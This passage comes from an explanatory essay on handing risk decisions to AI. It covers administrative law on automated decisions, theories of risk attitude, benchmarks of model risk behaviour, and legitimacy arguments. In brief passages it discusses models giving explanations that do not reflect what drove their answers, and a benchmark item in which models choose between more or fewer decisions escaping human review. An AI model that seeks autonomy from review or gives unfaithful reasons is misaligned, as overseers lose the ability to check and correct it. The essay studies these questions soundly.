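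Even a careful approval may turn out to be wrong, and the owner then faces the same problem the Air Force had with its cracked aircraft. Suppose a thousand ships use the same controller, each making 30 risky decisions a day, and engineers discover that it underestimates the danger of fog. An interim acceptance of five days would cover 150,000 more decisions. Whoever approves the controller should therefore decide beforehand who can suspend it and what the ships will do without it.

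## Can a public body hand its discretion to a machine?

Ministers, agencies and regulators accept many risks on the public's behalf, for example when they license a chemical plant or a rocket launch. A company can largely choose who or what runs its plant, as long as it remains liable. A public body has less freedom, because its power to decide comes from legislation that usually names who should use it. If the body hands a decision to the wrong person or machine, the decision may be unlawful.

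### Two rules that pull against each other

Suppose a British statute lets a minister license a hazardous plant if "satisfied" that the remaining risk is acceptable. Courts presume that Parliament chose the minister deliberately, so the minister can't simply pass the decision to a consultant. Philip Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, explained in his lecture *AI and Public Law* (2025) that if someone else decides, the person Parliament chose has not done the job and may escape responsibility for it.

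The minister must also not "fetter" the discretion by following a policy blindly. A policy of refusing plants within 500 metres of a school is lawful, but the minister must be willing to listen to an applicant with an unusual case. Sales worries that software applying one model to every case would not allow for unusual cases.

The two rules together make the decision hard to automate lawfully. A rigid program may fetter the minister's discretion. A current AI model can read an unusual application and depart from the policy, but it is then exercising the discretion Parliament gave to the minister.

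Using AI as an adviser mostly avoids the dilemma. Courts let ministers take advice, provided they do not simply approve whatever they are advised to do. Sales suggests that an automated system could be lawful if a human decision-maker oversees it meaningfully, considers all the relevant data, and has the authority and competence to change the result.

### Officials who act as the minister

Ministers cannot read every file, so officials decide many matters for them. In *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), a food company challenged a wartime order taking over its factory. An official had made the decision without the minister's personal involvement. The Court of Appeal upheld the order because in law an official's decision is the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it.

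The *Carltona* principle could arguably be extended to software, because ministers need help with the volume of work and could answer to Parliament for choosing a bad program, just as for choosing an incompetent official. But a judicial statement of the principle, which Illingworth quotes in *Medieval institutions*, covers a member of the minister's department "for whom he accepts responsibility", and a program is not a member of a department in any ordinary sense. Sales says nobody can assume that the principle extends to automated systems, or that a statutory power to delegate to a person includes a power to delegate to a machine.

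The question is still open in Britain. The Law Commission's *14th programme of Law Reform* (2025) lists, among unanswered "fundamental legal questions", whether a public body may lawfully use an automated system to carry out a particular statutory function. The commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, plans to examine the subject and may recommend legislation.

*Carltona* also does not apply when a statute requires the minister to decide personally. The legal blog Administrative Law Matters discusses an Australian example, *Davis v Minister for Immigration* (2023). The minister had a personal power to replace a tribunal's decision with a more favourable one, but junior officials screened the requests and some never reached the minister. The High Court held that the officials had exceeded their authority because they were in effect judging the public interest themselves.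 This matters for AI because Sales suggests using it to flag cases that need closer human attention, and a system that also determines which cases the minister never sees may be deciding those cases.

### Does a decision need a mind?

The best-known case on computers and official decisions is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest, and asked it to cancel the interest. According to the court, a tax officer typed some details into a computer template and sent the resulting letter without reading it. The letter stated that the office would accept A$839,115.43, including interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money and paid on time. The tax office later said that it had sent the letter by mistake, and refused to cancel most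 of the interest.

Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They accepted that the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The officer had never reached a conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought an agency should not be able to disown what looked like a decision by pointing to what its officer had privately intended. He also warned that the legal idea of a decision "cannot be static", since automated systems already made some decisions without any human mental process. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal (The Tax Institute, 2018). The academic article *Deliberation and automation* later argued, like Kerr, for a more flexible reading of "decision".

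The majority's reasoning in *Pintarich* creates a problem for AI, although the case concerned a careless form letter and nobody had asked the computer to judge anything. Suppose a regulator's AI system emails a chemical plant permission to keep running with a failed pressure sensor, and no official has considered the matter. If permission requires a mental process, the plant may have none, even though its managers relied on the email in good faith. A court might also tell neighbours who challenged the permission that there was no decision to challenge.

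### Statutes that let the computer decide

A legislature can avoid this problem by expressly authorising the computer. Britain did so for welfare benefits in the Social Security Act 1998, whose section on the *Use of computers* allows a decision to be made "by a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Counsel's *Good decision making* points out that the Act assumes human responsibility and long predates the widespread use of AI. Australia has allowed computer programs to make immigration decisions since 2001, according to LSJ, a law journal.

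Australia now has a standard way of drafting these provisions. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from OPC, the office that drafts federal legislation, says that a computer needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision. The legislation must also identify, by position or title, a person who has ultimate responsibility, usually by providing that the computer's decision is "taken to be made" by that person. OPC warns that parliamentary committees will look closely at any proposal to automate discretion. Its examples of discretion include deciding whether to grant a licence.

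This legal fiction lets people affected by a decision know whose decision it is, even though the named person may not have thought about it. If a system grants 3,000 licences a year in a chief executive's name, the chief executive may be legally responsible for all of them without having read any.

In 2026 an Australian bill to control the cost of the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) went further. The government described automation under the bill as a way to handle tasks such as claims and payments. But in an article for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the former human rights commissioner Edward Santow and Sarah Sacher pointed out that the bill expressly covered discretion and evaluative judgement. It could therefore let a computer decide how much support a disabled person needs. It also replaced ordinary internal review of automated decisions with a power for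 the agency's chief executive to intervene. Feedbagel's *NDIS reform bill proposes unprecedented expansion of automated government decision-making* quotes a clause that also covered "a state of mind being formed", which would remove the obstacle in *Pintarich*.

An amendment required the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, according to the Australian Government's *Changes to NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for future generations) Bill 2026* (2026). The bill became law on 20 August (Weisenberger, *Robodebt encore?*, 2026). Its final round of amendments also covered the power to ban unsafe providers, which is much closer to risk acceptance. That power may now be given to qualified and experienced staff of a specified rank, according to the Australian Government's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future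 Generations)* (2026).

The law alarmed critics partly because of Robodebt, an automated scheme that wrongly told hundreds of thousands of Australians that they owed the government money. In September the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill that would prohibit automating discretionary judgements, with some exceptions (OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government was unlikely to support the bill because it was preparing its own framework, according to a news report (Kate Chaney MP, *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care*, 2026). New Zealand has no overarching law on the subject either, and its government asked for a review in April (New Zealand Law Commission, *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government*, 2026).

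### The American rules

The US Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, but Congress may let agencies fill in the details if it provides an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The phrase comes from the tariff case *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States* (1928). Courts apply the rule leniently. In 2001 the Supreme Court accepted an instruction to set air quality limits at the level "requisite to protect the public health", which leaves the agency to work out how much risk that allows.

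Federal law separately bars agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental" functions, which it reserves for government employees. These include using discretion to apply federal authority and making value judgements on the government's behalf, but not gathering information or giving advice. NIST similarly allows only government personnel to authorise an information system. The contracting ban concerns contractors, so it does not clearly cover software that an agency runs itself. But if a company supplies and maintains the model and chooses its default behaviour, the agency may also be contracting out some of the value judgements.

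In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court considered both kinds of delegation. Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to fund affordable telephone and internet services, and the commission relied on a private company to estimate how much money was needed. The Court upheld the arrangement, finding that Congress had given enough guidance and that the company only advised while the commission made the decisions. An agency could make the same argument about an AI system if it actually reviewed the system's proposals.

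Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that machine learning could fit comfortably within existing American doctrine. Officials have to give a learning algorithm a mathematical objective, which will usually be more precise than anything in a statute and so should satisfy the demand for an intelligible principle. Coglianese and Lehr also thought that the usual worry about delegating to private parties, that they will serve themselves, did not apply to an algorithm because it has no business interests.

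Suppose a safety agency trains an algorithm to choose which plants to inspect, and officials give an undetected dangerous fault 10 times the weight of an inspection. The system should then inspect any plant with more than a 10 percent chance of such a fault. If officials raise the weight to 20 times, the threshold falls to 5 percent. In both cases, officials set the criterion and anyone can see it.

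The argument is weaker for a general-purpose AI model, which may fill gaps in its instructions with its own defaults, as Alhazmi's plant controller did. An instruction to "protect the public without burdening industry unnecessarily" is no more precise than a typical statute. Coglianese and Lehr argued only that automation could be lawful, and accepted that an agency might have other good reasons to avoid it.

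### Treating an AI as an expert agency

Legislatures have long delegated to agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. People who delegate to AI face much the same problem, so in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* Nicholas Caputo suggests borrowing the solutions legislatures use with agencies.

An AI delegate would have a specific, limited purpose and clear guidance. Some matters, such as critical risk thresholds, would be reserved for human designers or at least require substantial human instruction and oversight. The AI would have to give reasons for its decisions, as agencies must, because a court can check whether an agency considered the evidence even when it can't judge the science. The public could also comment on proposed rules, and the AI would have to consider and respond to their comments.

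In Caputo's example above, an AI proposes the threshold at which a company must evaluate its systems comprehensively, and an accountable human may still need to approve it. Setting the threshold is partly a decision about how much risk to accept, even though the threshold only triggers an evaluation. Suppose the AI proposes raising it so that 4 of a company's 20 systems get the full evaluation instead of 10. The company would be accepting the risk of releasing six systems with lighter checks, which is a good reason to keep the human approval.

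Public participation can help to set a risk criterion at design time, but it is little use for run-time decisions. For example, neighbours can comment on how much extra risk a chemical plant may run when a sensor fails, but nobody can consult them once the pressure is rising.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An agency consists of people, so a parliamentary committee can question an official, compare the answers with colleagues' accounts, and press for the official's removal. The law sometimes defines officials in these terms. Hall & Wilcox's *The adequacy of judicial review* explains that under Australia's constitution an "officer of the Commonwealth" is someone who was appointed, accepted an office and a salary, and can be removed. A computer system hardly fits that description. An agency can switch a model off, but this is more like replacing faulty equipment than dismissing someone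 for a bad decision.

A public body that delegates decisions to AI may also struggle to give the true reasons for them. American courts require agencies to give their true reasons, and British courts are wary of reasons that officials produce after someone challenges a decision, because even honest people rationalise. An AI model can write a fluent explanation that does not reflect what produced its answer. It might refuse a licence and cite the plant's old valves when the deciding factor was the applicant's poor English. Sales thinks courts may have to accept more after-the-event explanations from automated systems, but should examine them carefully, especially if the responsible official can't explain the result either.

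Supporters of delegation can reply that people are hard to inspect too. Caputo notes that algorithms are often, though not always, easier to explain and correct than humans, and hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings and monitoring its written reasoning will eventually reveal more than anyone can learn about an official's motives. Even without such tools, the agency could resubmit the refused application with only the English improved. If the model then grants the licence, its stated reason for refusing was at best incomplete. The same test wouldn't work on an inspector, who would remember the first application.

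Correcting an AI system can also fix every case it handles at once. Retraining an inspector who misunderstands a rule fixes only that person's cases, perhaps 50 a year. But a system that handles 5,000 cases a year may get them all wrong until somebody notices the error.

This reply is strong when the agency can test the system freely and has staff who know what to look for. It is much weaker when the supplier keeps the system's workings secret to protect its intellectual property, which Sales identifies as one source of opacity. The agency might then know less about how its software accepts risks than about how one of its own officials does.

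## Whose attitude to risk should the machine apply?

People who agree on how likely and how serious the possible outcomes are may still disagree about whether to accept a risk, because they have different risk attitudes. A risk attitude is how strongly someone prefers a safer option to a riskier one with a better expected result. An official who licenses chemical plants already has a risk attitude, but a machine gets one from whoever designs, trains or configures it.

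In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Johanna Thoma (2022) argues that the right attitude to risk depends on whom the machine represents. It could be a moral proxy for its user, deciding as that person would have in a single case, or for the designer or regulator, who settles how thousands of machines will behave. Thoma calls the choice between them the moral proxy problem.

### One life for certain, or a chance of three

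Suppose a computerised rescue centre has one team and two fatal accidents to attend. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50 percent chance of saving three people and will otherwise save nobody. The expected number of lives saved at the second is 0.5 × 3, or 1.5.

A risk-neutral decision-maker considers only the expected result, so it sends the team to the second accident. A risk-averse one will accept a lower expected result to reduce the chance of a bad outcome, and may prefer the first. Thoma believes many human coordinators would save the one person, and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral. If the chance of saving three fell to 34 percent, the expected number saved would be 1.02, and risk neutrality would still require the team to leave behind someone it could certainly have saved.

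Economists often explain caution about money by pointing out that each extra pound matters less to someone who already has plenty. That could explain why a person takes £100 for certain over a 50 percent chance of £300. It can't explain the rescue case, because the third person's life is worth as much as the first person's, so a coordinator who saves the one person is averse to the risk itself.

Many decision theorists consider that kind of caution irrational. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, defends it with a theory called risk-weighted expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, the theory says that

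**value = worse outcome + r(chance of the better outcome) × improvement**

The function r converts a probability into a weight, and it may differ from person to person. If r leaves probabilities unchanged, the formula gives the ordinary expected value. A cautious person might square the probabilities, so that a 50 percent chance gets a weight of 0.25. Responding to the second accident is then worth 0.25 × 3, or 0.75 lives, less than the one life the team can save for certain.

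Engineers usually make machines risk neutral without discussing it. They specify how good each outcome is and program or train the machine to maximise the expected total. Thoma objects that this settles a question on which reasonable people differ.

### Changing lanes

In Thoma's other case, a self-driving car in Britain is approaching a person stumbling at the side of the road. If the car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 percent chance of hitting and killing that person. If it moves over, there is a 0.1 percent chance that a car coming from behind will crash into it, killing the two people in the other car. The self-driving car's passenger is safe either way.

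The expected number of deaths is 0.003 if the car stays in its lane and 0.002 if it changes lanes, so a risk-neutral car would change lanes. Thoma thinks many people, even with time to reflect, would stay in the lane to rule out killing two people.

This is a less convincing example of ordinary caution, because staying makes it three times as likely that somebody will die. In Buchak's formula, a driver whose r squares probabilities would still change lanes. For staying to come out ahead, r would have to raise them to a power of about 480, and a person that cautious would save one life for certain rather than accept a 99 percent chance of saving three. A function that gave special weight to only the very worst outcomes could favour staying without requiring such extreme caution in other choices. Some drivers might also stay because steering into another car's path feels worse than failing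 to avoid a pedestrian, but Thoma's example excludes such reasons.

### A hundred thousand cases

A coordinator might face the rescue decision once in a career, but a designer whose software runs in many rescue centres decides it for all of them. Over 100 such emergencies, always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always gambling saves 150 on average, with only about a 0.04 percent chance of saving fewer than 100.

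Suppose a regulator must settle 100,000 cases like the lane change. If the cars always stay in lane, about 300 people will die. If they always change lanes, about 200 will. These totals are unlikely to vary much by chance. If the cases are independent, the binomial distribution gives a chance of about 0.14 percent that staying would kill fewer than 250 people (Thoma's figure is under 0.1 percent), and about 0.7 percent that changing lanes would kill more than 250. The chance that changing lanes would kill more people than staying is roughly 1 in 11,000.

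A regulator who chose to stay in lane would therefore accept about 100 extra deaths for almost no protection against a worse total. Thoma considers substantial caution in individual cases unreasonable from the regulator's position. A user who would stay in lane does not contradict the regulator, because the user never faces the choice between 300 deaths and 200.

If the software copies the user's caution, its designers know that more people will almost certainly die. If it follows the regulator, the rescue centre will sometimes save nobody when its staff would have saved someone. Thoma adds that this conflict makes it harder for designers and users to share responsibility, since each group could be answering for a choice that makes sense only from the other's position.

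### When every copy makes the same mistake

Thoma's calculation assumes that the cases are independent, so bad luck in one doesn't affect the next. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives a simple example of why repetition makes gambling more attractive. Many people would refuse a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails, but would accept a hundred of them. The average gain is $125 a bet, and the chance of losing money overall is about 7 percent. But if all hundred bets depended on the same coin toss, there would be an even chance of losing $75,000.

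The risks taken by copies of one AI model are partly correlated. Human drivers misjudge speeds in different ways, so their errors tend to cancel out, but if a model misjudges how fast cars approach from behind, every car running it will make that mistake. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that a few models may come to make decisions that millions of people used to make separately, and that automated systems often behave in correlated ways.

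Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the model has this fault, and that with the fault, changing lanes has a 0.4 percent chance of killing two people. If the fault is present, about 800 people would die over 100,000 cases. The last row of the table shows a third policy, in which the regulator reviews the first 5,000 lane changes and, if the fault appears, orders the cars to stay in lane from then on.

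| Policy | Deaths if the model is sound | Deaths if it has the fault | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stay in lane | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Always change lanes | 200 | 800 | 260 |
| Change lanes, with a review after 5,000 cases | 200 | 325 | 213 |

Changing lanes still has a lower expected toll than staying, but it now carries a one-in-ten chance of a disaster. More cases no longer reduce that chance. With a million cases, the regulator would still face a one-in-ten chance of about 8,000 deaths.

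Caution is now reasonable for the regulator too. Buchak's formula with squared probabilities gives the 90 percent chance that the model is sound a weight of 0.81. The weighted toll from always changing lanes is 800 − 0.81 × 600, or 314, which is worse than the 300 from staying in lane. A regulator with this attitude to risk would therefore stay in lane, although the attitude made no difference when the cases were independent. If the chance of the fault were above one in six, even a risk-neutral regulator would stay.

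The 10 percent is an assumption and would be hard to estimate in practice. Staying in lane could also hide a shared error, such as wrong predictions by the model about how pedestrians stumble. Caution would then not clearly favour either policy.

The review helps because the regulator does not have to settle every case at once. A sound model would cause about 5 fatal crashes in the first 5,000 lane changes and a faulty one about 20, a large enough difference to notice. The weighted toll falls to 224, so the cautious regulator can let the cars change lanes after all. The regulator would need to repeat the review after each software update.

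### Users, makers, regulators and the people in danger

The case for following the **user** is strongest when the user bears the risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between a proxy agent, which acts as its user would, and an off-the-shelf tool, which pursues good results using an attitude to risk its developer has chosen. An AI that invests someone's retirement savings could reasonably be a proxy. They cite a broker's comparison of two portfolios between 1970 and 2014. The cautious one turned $10,000 into about $390,000 and lost 14 percent at its worst, while the aggressive one reached about $892,000 but lost 44 percent at its worst. Neither choice is obviously wrong, and Thoma notes that a liberal state normally leaves such disagreements to individuals.

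That argument is much weaker in the lane-change case, where the user is in no danger. Following the user's attitude can also make a machine reckless. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a car that drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit because its passenger is very averse to being late.

Perhaps the machine should instead follow the attitude of the **people exposed** to the risk. Thoma reviews the arguments in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), using the example of a patient who can either lose two years of life for certain or take a 10 percent chance of losing eighteen. The gamble has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but the patient may prefer the certain loss. If the patient dislikes risk for its own sake, a doctor who gambles deprives them of something they value, even if they end up losing no years. If the patient is cautious only as a strategy for living longer, it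 is less clear that the doctor must be cautious too.

A self-driving car can't ask a stumbling pedestrian about their attitude to risk. When people's attitudes are unknown, Buchak proposes choosing as the most cautious reasonable person would. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues reply that caution can also harm people by denying them a chance of something better. In a later conference talk, Buchak (2026) argued that taking risks for another person is closely connected to distributing benefits and burdens between people.

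For the lane change, though, the attitudes of those exposed may hardly matter. Suppose a million people are all equally likely to be the pedestrian or one of the two passengers. Staying in lane 100,000 times gives each of them a 300 in 1 million chance of being killed. Changing lanes gives each a 200 in 1 million chance, or 260 in 1 million with the possible fault included. A timid person and a gambler would both prefer the lower chance, so both would want the cars to change lanes. A regulator who refuses because of the possible 800 deaths must therefore care about large disasters for reasons beyond each person's chance of survival. HSE's separate guideline for accidents that kill fifty or more suggests that regulators do. If people know whether they will be the pedestrian or a passenger, their interests conflict, and no attitude to risk can settle whose safety comes first.

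The **maker** has a claim to a say because it shares responsibility for what the machine does and may be sued for it. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers' own risk attitudes deserve some weight. But a maker might want to avoid a crash that kills two people mainly because of the publicity, which is a poor reason to accept more deaths overall.

That leaves the regulator, who can see the total risk and has less commercial interest in it. Thoma points out that letting regulators decide would give governments control over decisions that individuals used to make for themselves. This loss of individual control seems acceptable where the danger falls mostly on strangers, since drivers had no right to decide how much danger strangers should face. It is harder to justify for decisions about someone's own savings or medical treatment.

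### Should users be able to adjust the setting?

One compromise is to let users choose how cautious their machine is. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a range of arrangements, from copying the user's attitude to risk completely to fixing one attitude for everyone. In between, a developer could copy the user's attitude within limits that would rule out, for example, an investment agent that put everything into lottery tickets. The developer could also offer a menu of machines with published track records, or make a machine more cautious when the stakes are higher.

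Supporters of adjustable ethics settings in cars think it would be paternalistic to impose a single setting on everybody. Thoma relates an objection from Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, who argue that adjustable settings would create a collective-action problem. Suppose a selfish setting reduces the annual risk to a car's owner by 1 in a million, but the other cars add 3 in a million to that risk if they all use it too. Each owner is safer choosing the selfish setting whatever the others do, yet if all of them choose it, each one's risk rises by 2 in a million. They would all be safer under a mandatory unselfish setting, so they have good reason to agree to one.

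This is a strong argument against letting owners shift danger onto other people, but a weaker one for imposing risk neutrality. In Thoma's cases, other machines' choices don't affect the odds in any one emergency, so a cautious rescue coordinator gains nothing by agreeing to a common rule. The regulator needs a different justification, such as fewer deaths overall.

*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* proposes having neither personal nor mandatory settings. This might spare engineers from programming explicit choices between victims, but any car must still travel at some speed and leave some distance to the car in front, and both involve a trade-off between safety and time.

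Adjustable settings also depend on users being able to say what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that an AI agent with no preferences of its own can still act against its user's wishes, because people can't fully articulate their preferences. The study compares agents that follow written instructions with agents that learn from their users' past choices between lotteries. Past choices can mislead an agent too. Clatterbuck and colleagues note that someone who rewards an agent for making only safe investments may end up with too little to retire on, the outcome they most wanted to avoid.

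### The attitudes models already have

General-purpose AI models show attitudes to risk even when nobody has deliberately chosen one for them. Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *AI as Decision-Maker*, tested 30 models and found them generally cautious, though some were neutral or risk-seeking. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, report that newer models are mostly closer to neutral. They offered each model a choice between a guaranteed payment and a gamble with even odds, and varied the payment to find where the model switched.

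Many of the newer models calculated the expected values and chose the option with the higher one, whatever the scenario. The main exception was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which was strongly risk-averse in 6 of 13 realistic scenarios. In one scenario, the model could make a guaranteed 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or gamble on getting either 80 or 10. In a sample response, Opus 5 took the 14, reasoning that it should not try to maximise its own autonomy. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned down a guaranteed 34 for the same gamble, because its expected value was 45.

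*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports that most models chose a certain option over a risky one with the same expected value. These models could still be nearly risk-neutral, since choosing certainty didn't reduce their expected value. The models also showed little of the human tendency to weigh losses about twice as heavily as gains.

The models' near-neutrality toward risk roughly matches what Thoma recommends for a regulator's proxy, but it is not consistent across stakes. When Mikaelson and colleagues raised the expected value of a gamble from $10 to $10 million, GPT-5.6 Sol went from risk-neutral to giving up about 8 percent of the expected value for certainty, and Claude Sonnet 5 went from giving up 10 percent to 24 percent. A company that tested a model only on small sums could misjudge how it would handle large ones.

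Some models also changed their attitude to risk depending on whom they were deciding for. In place of a gamble worth 10 tokens on average, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 would accept a certain payment of as little as about 9.6 tokens for itself, but only 7.8 for a person. Four of the nine models made no such distinction. Opus 5's caution was less stable than the other leading models' neutrality. Showing it the certain payments one at a time rather than together moved its switching point by about 1.5 tokens.

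All these gambles had even odds. Mikaelson and colleagues did not test small chances of disaster, such as the 0.1 percent in the lane-change case. They also caution that a model's choices between lotteries may not predict what it does when it acts as an agent. A regulator could use their benchmark to see that two models differ, but not to learn how either would respond to a small chance of a fatal accident.

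## Do the people exposed have a claim to a human decision?

A company could give its AI system a sensible attitude to risk and still wrong the people it endangers. The families beside the chemical plant might agree with every number in the controller's calculation, but object that nobody asked them, or that they face the danger while other people take the profit. Some philosophers would say the families have a claim to a decision by a human, or at least by someone who has to answer to them. Others would say they have a claim to the best decision available, even if a machine makes it.

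### When the total is good but the risk is unfair

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines a gas leak in the machine room of a chemical factory. Only one person on site can repair it, and that person would have a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion just after finishing the job. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a 0.1 percent chance of dying. Sending the repairer means 0.9 expected deaths and releasing the gas means 10, so anyone who counts only expected deaths must send the repairer. Hansson thinks a rational person could refuse, because sending the repairer would be unfair to them and infringe their rights.

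Ten deaths is a lot to accept for the sake of fairness, and many people would send the repairer anyway. But most of them would probably want to ask the repairer first, which would make no sense if only the total harm mattered.

Standard risk analysis allows a risk if the total benefits outweigh the total risks, no matter who gets the benefits or bears the risks. Hansson starts instead from each person's provisional right not to have risk imposed on them, and looks for a rule for when that right can be overridden. Allowing a risk only when it benefits the person who bears it would be too strict, because it would rule out a stranger's car journey, which endangers pedestrians without benefiting them. People can solve that problem by exchanging risks, so that you may drive past my house if I may drive past yours. They can also exchange different kinds of risk. You may live near a factory that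 makes something you never buy, while people in another town live near a factory that makes something you do.

Such exchanges can still be unjust. Hansson describes a society in which everyone gains, but one class does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society. His final rule therefore allows exposing a person to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage".

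Under this rule, the chemical company would have to justify endangering these particular families, and a controller could not derive that justification from its instrument readings. The company might cite local jobs, or the dangers that people elsewhere accept to make things the families use. Van Lier and colleagues would also ask whether the families could get protection or redress. Hansson calls the rule preliminary and does not specify what a fair share is, so people who accept the rule could still disagree about the plant.

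A controller can also make the distribution of risk less fair while it operates. Suppose the plant must release a little gas ten times a year, and can send it north over 100 people or south over 120. Each release gives everyone beneath it a 1 in 1 million chance of death. A controller that minimises expected deaths will always send the gas north, causing 0.001 expected deaths a year. Each northern resident then faces a 1 in 100,000 risk of death each year, and the southern residents face none. Alternating between north and south would raise expected deaths to 0.0011 a year but halve the highest individual risk. Anyone who reviewed the releases one at a time would approve each of them and miss the unfairness.

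### Who decides, who benefits and who is exposed

Douglas and colleagues identify three roles in any risk: the decision-maker, the beneficiary and the person exposed. Someone who climbs a mountain alone for pleasure fills all three. The owners of a chemical plant decide and benefit while the neighbours are exposed, which gives the owners a reason to take too much risk. A regulator decides how much danger one group may impose on another, and ideally neither benefits nor faces the danger.

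An AI controller earns no profit and cannot be poisoned, but it can still be a biased regulator because the owners chose it and its criterion. If they set the criterion to value production highly, the controller's decisions will favour them as reliably as a loyal manager's would.

The neighbours depend on the owners' decisions, and this dependence can become domination. In republican political theory, people are dominated when someone has arbitrary power over them, so that they are subject to decisions in which they have no say. Douglas and colleagues take up an account by Maheshwari and Nyholm, in which imposing a risk is dominating if the people exposed depend on a more powerful decision-maker and cannot limit or control the risk. The power stops being arbitrary if effective rules known to both sides limit it, or if the people exposed have asked the decision-maker to decide for them and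 can hold it to account.

Their example is a company testing robotaxis in a suburb. The passengers depend on the company but chose to ride, and the company is accountable to them. Pedestrians and other drivers made no such choice. Within the limits of traffic law, the company decides how its cars will treat them, and they can do little except campaign for a ban.

Human drivers also endanger pedestrians without asking their permission, but most drivers are sometimes pedestrians too, so they take part in the kind of exchange Hansson describes. Each driver also controls only one car. A robotaxi company doesn't face the physical risk it imposes on pedestrians, and a software update could make its whole fleet pass closer to cyclists overnight.

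Domination alone does not give anyone a claim to a *human* decision. If the company hired human drivers and gave them secret instructions about how close to pass, the cyclists would have no more say than before. Neighbours who had voted on a controller's rules would have more power over it than over a plant manager who ignored them. The objection supports a claim to some control over the decision, but a further argument is needed to show that a person must make the decision.

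### The argument against delegation

One version of that argument has three premises:

1. Accepting a risk on behalf of other people exercises power over them.
2. Whoever holds such power must be able to justify its use to those people, who must be able to question and replace the holder.
3. A machine cannot be a party of this kind.
4. Therefore, a machine may not hold the power to accept risk for others.

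Lazar's *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022) supports the first two premises. It defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options or attitudes when they can't do the same to you. Keeping the plant running with a failed sensor changes the neighbours' prospects in this way.

Lazar argues that using power wisely is not enough to give someone a right to it. The powerful must also keep within limits, follow proper procedures and have authorisation from the community, usually through democratic processes. The community must be able to check that they meet these conditions. Lazar imagines a town that secretly selects 1,000 residents at random to enforce its litter laws and keeps no record of their names. If one of them orders you to pick up some litter, you cannot tell whether they have any right to. Lazar concludes that the town has failed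 to give these residents any authority.

This leads to a duty to explain, which Lazar thinks the powerful owe mainly to the whole political community and only partly to the individuals affected by a decision. They needn't explain every decision, but a reasonably competent citizen must be able to find out whether the system is working within its authority. The explanation should state what rules and evidence the system uses, who is responsible for it, and whether a small change would have reversed the result. For example, the owner of the ship in fog would have to disclose that the ship's speed depended on whether someone had set the disproportion factor above or below 2.

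Lazar also argues that people who don't know how a system decides must take seriously the chance that it decides unreliably. Hansson similarly argues that, for an outsider, the chance that experts are mistaken may be most of the risk. Suppose the plant's owners tell a neighbour that the yearly risk of death is 1 in 1 million. The neighbour thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the controller is badly flawed and the true risk is 1 in 1,000. For the neighbour, the total risk is about 11 in 1 million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the possibility that the owners are wrong. A good explanation could reduce that part of the risk without any change to the plant.

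The claim that a machine can't be questioned or replaced is harder to defend. Anyone can question a modern AI model, and its owner can replace it. But the model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, and nobody can make it bear the consequences of a bad decision. The claim is therefore plausible if justifying a decision means being accountable for it, but much weaker if it only means giving reasons.

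Even if all three premises are true, they allow a good deal of delegation, because a machine could exercise power that someone else holds. The neighbours can question the plant's owners, and a regulator can withdraw the owners' licence. Lazar accepts explanations of whole systems, so the owners might satisfy him without approving each decision if they could explain in public how their controller weighs danger against production. They could not do so if nobody understood the controller well enough to explain it, as may happen with a general-purpose AI model.

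Lazar also allows exceptions when the stakes are overwhelming. If an unauthorised machine could prevent a disaster in the next ten seconds, it might be right to let it act, though the community could still object that nobody had given it that authority. Pope Leo XIV seems to want a firmer limit. According to Catholic World News, he told AI scientists in October 2026 that decisions about life must stay under human oversight.

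### The threat of algocracy

The philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for government organised around computer algorithms, which structure and limit what people can do within it. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in them and understand them. Growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, in his view, and so threatens legitimacy.

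Danaher modelled the argument on David Estlund's discussion of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best. If good results were all that made a government legitimate, the people most likely to achieve them should be in charge. Estlund resists that conclusion because a government must be able to justify its procedures in terms its citizens can understand. Danaher thinks algorithms are even less likely than human experts to meet this condition.

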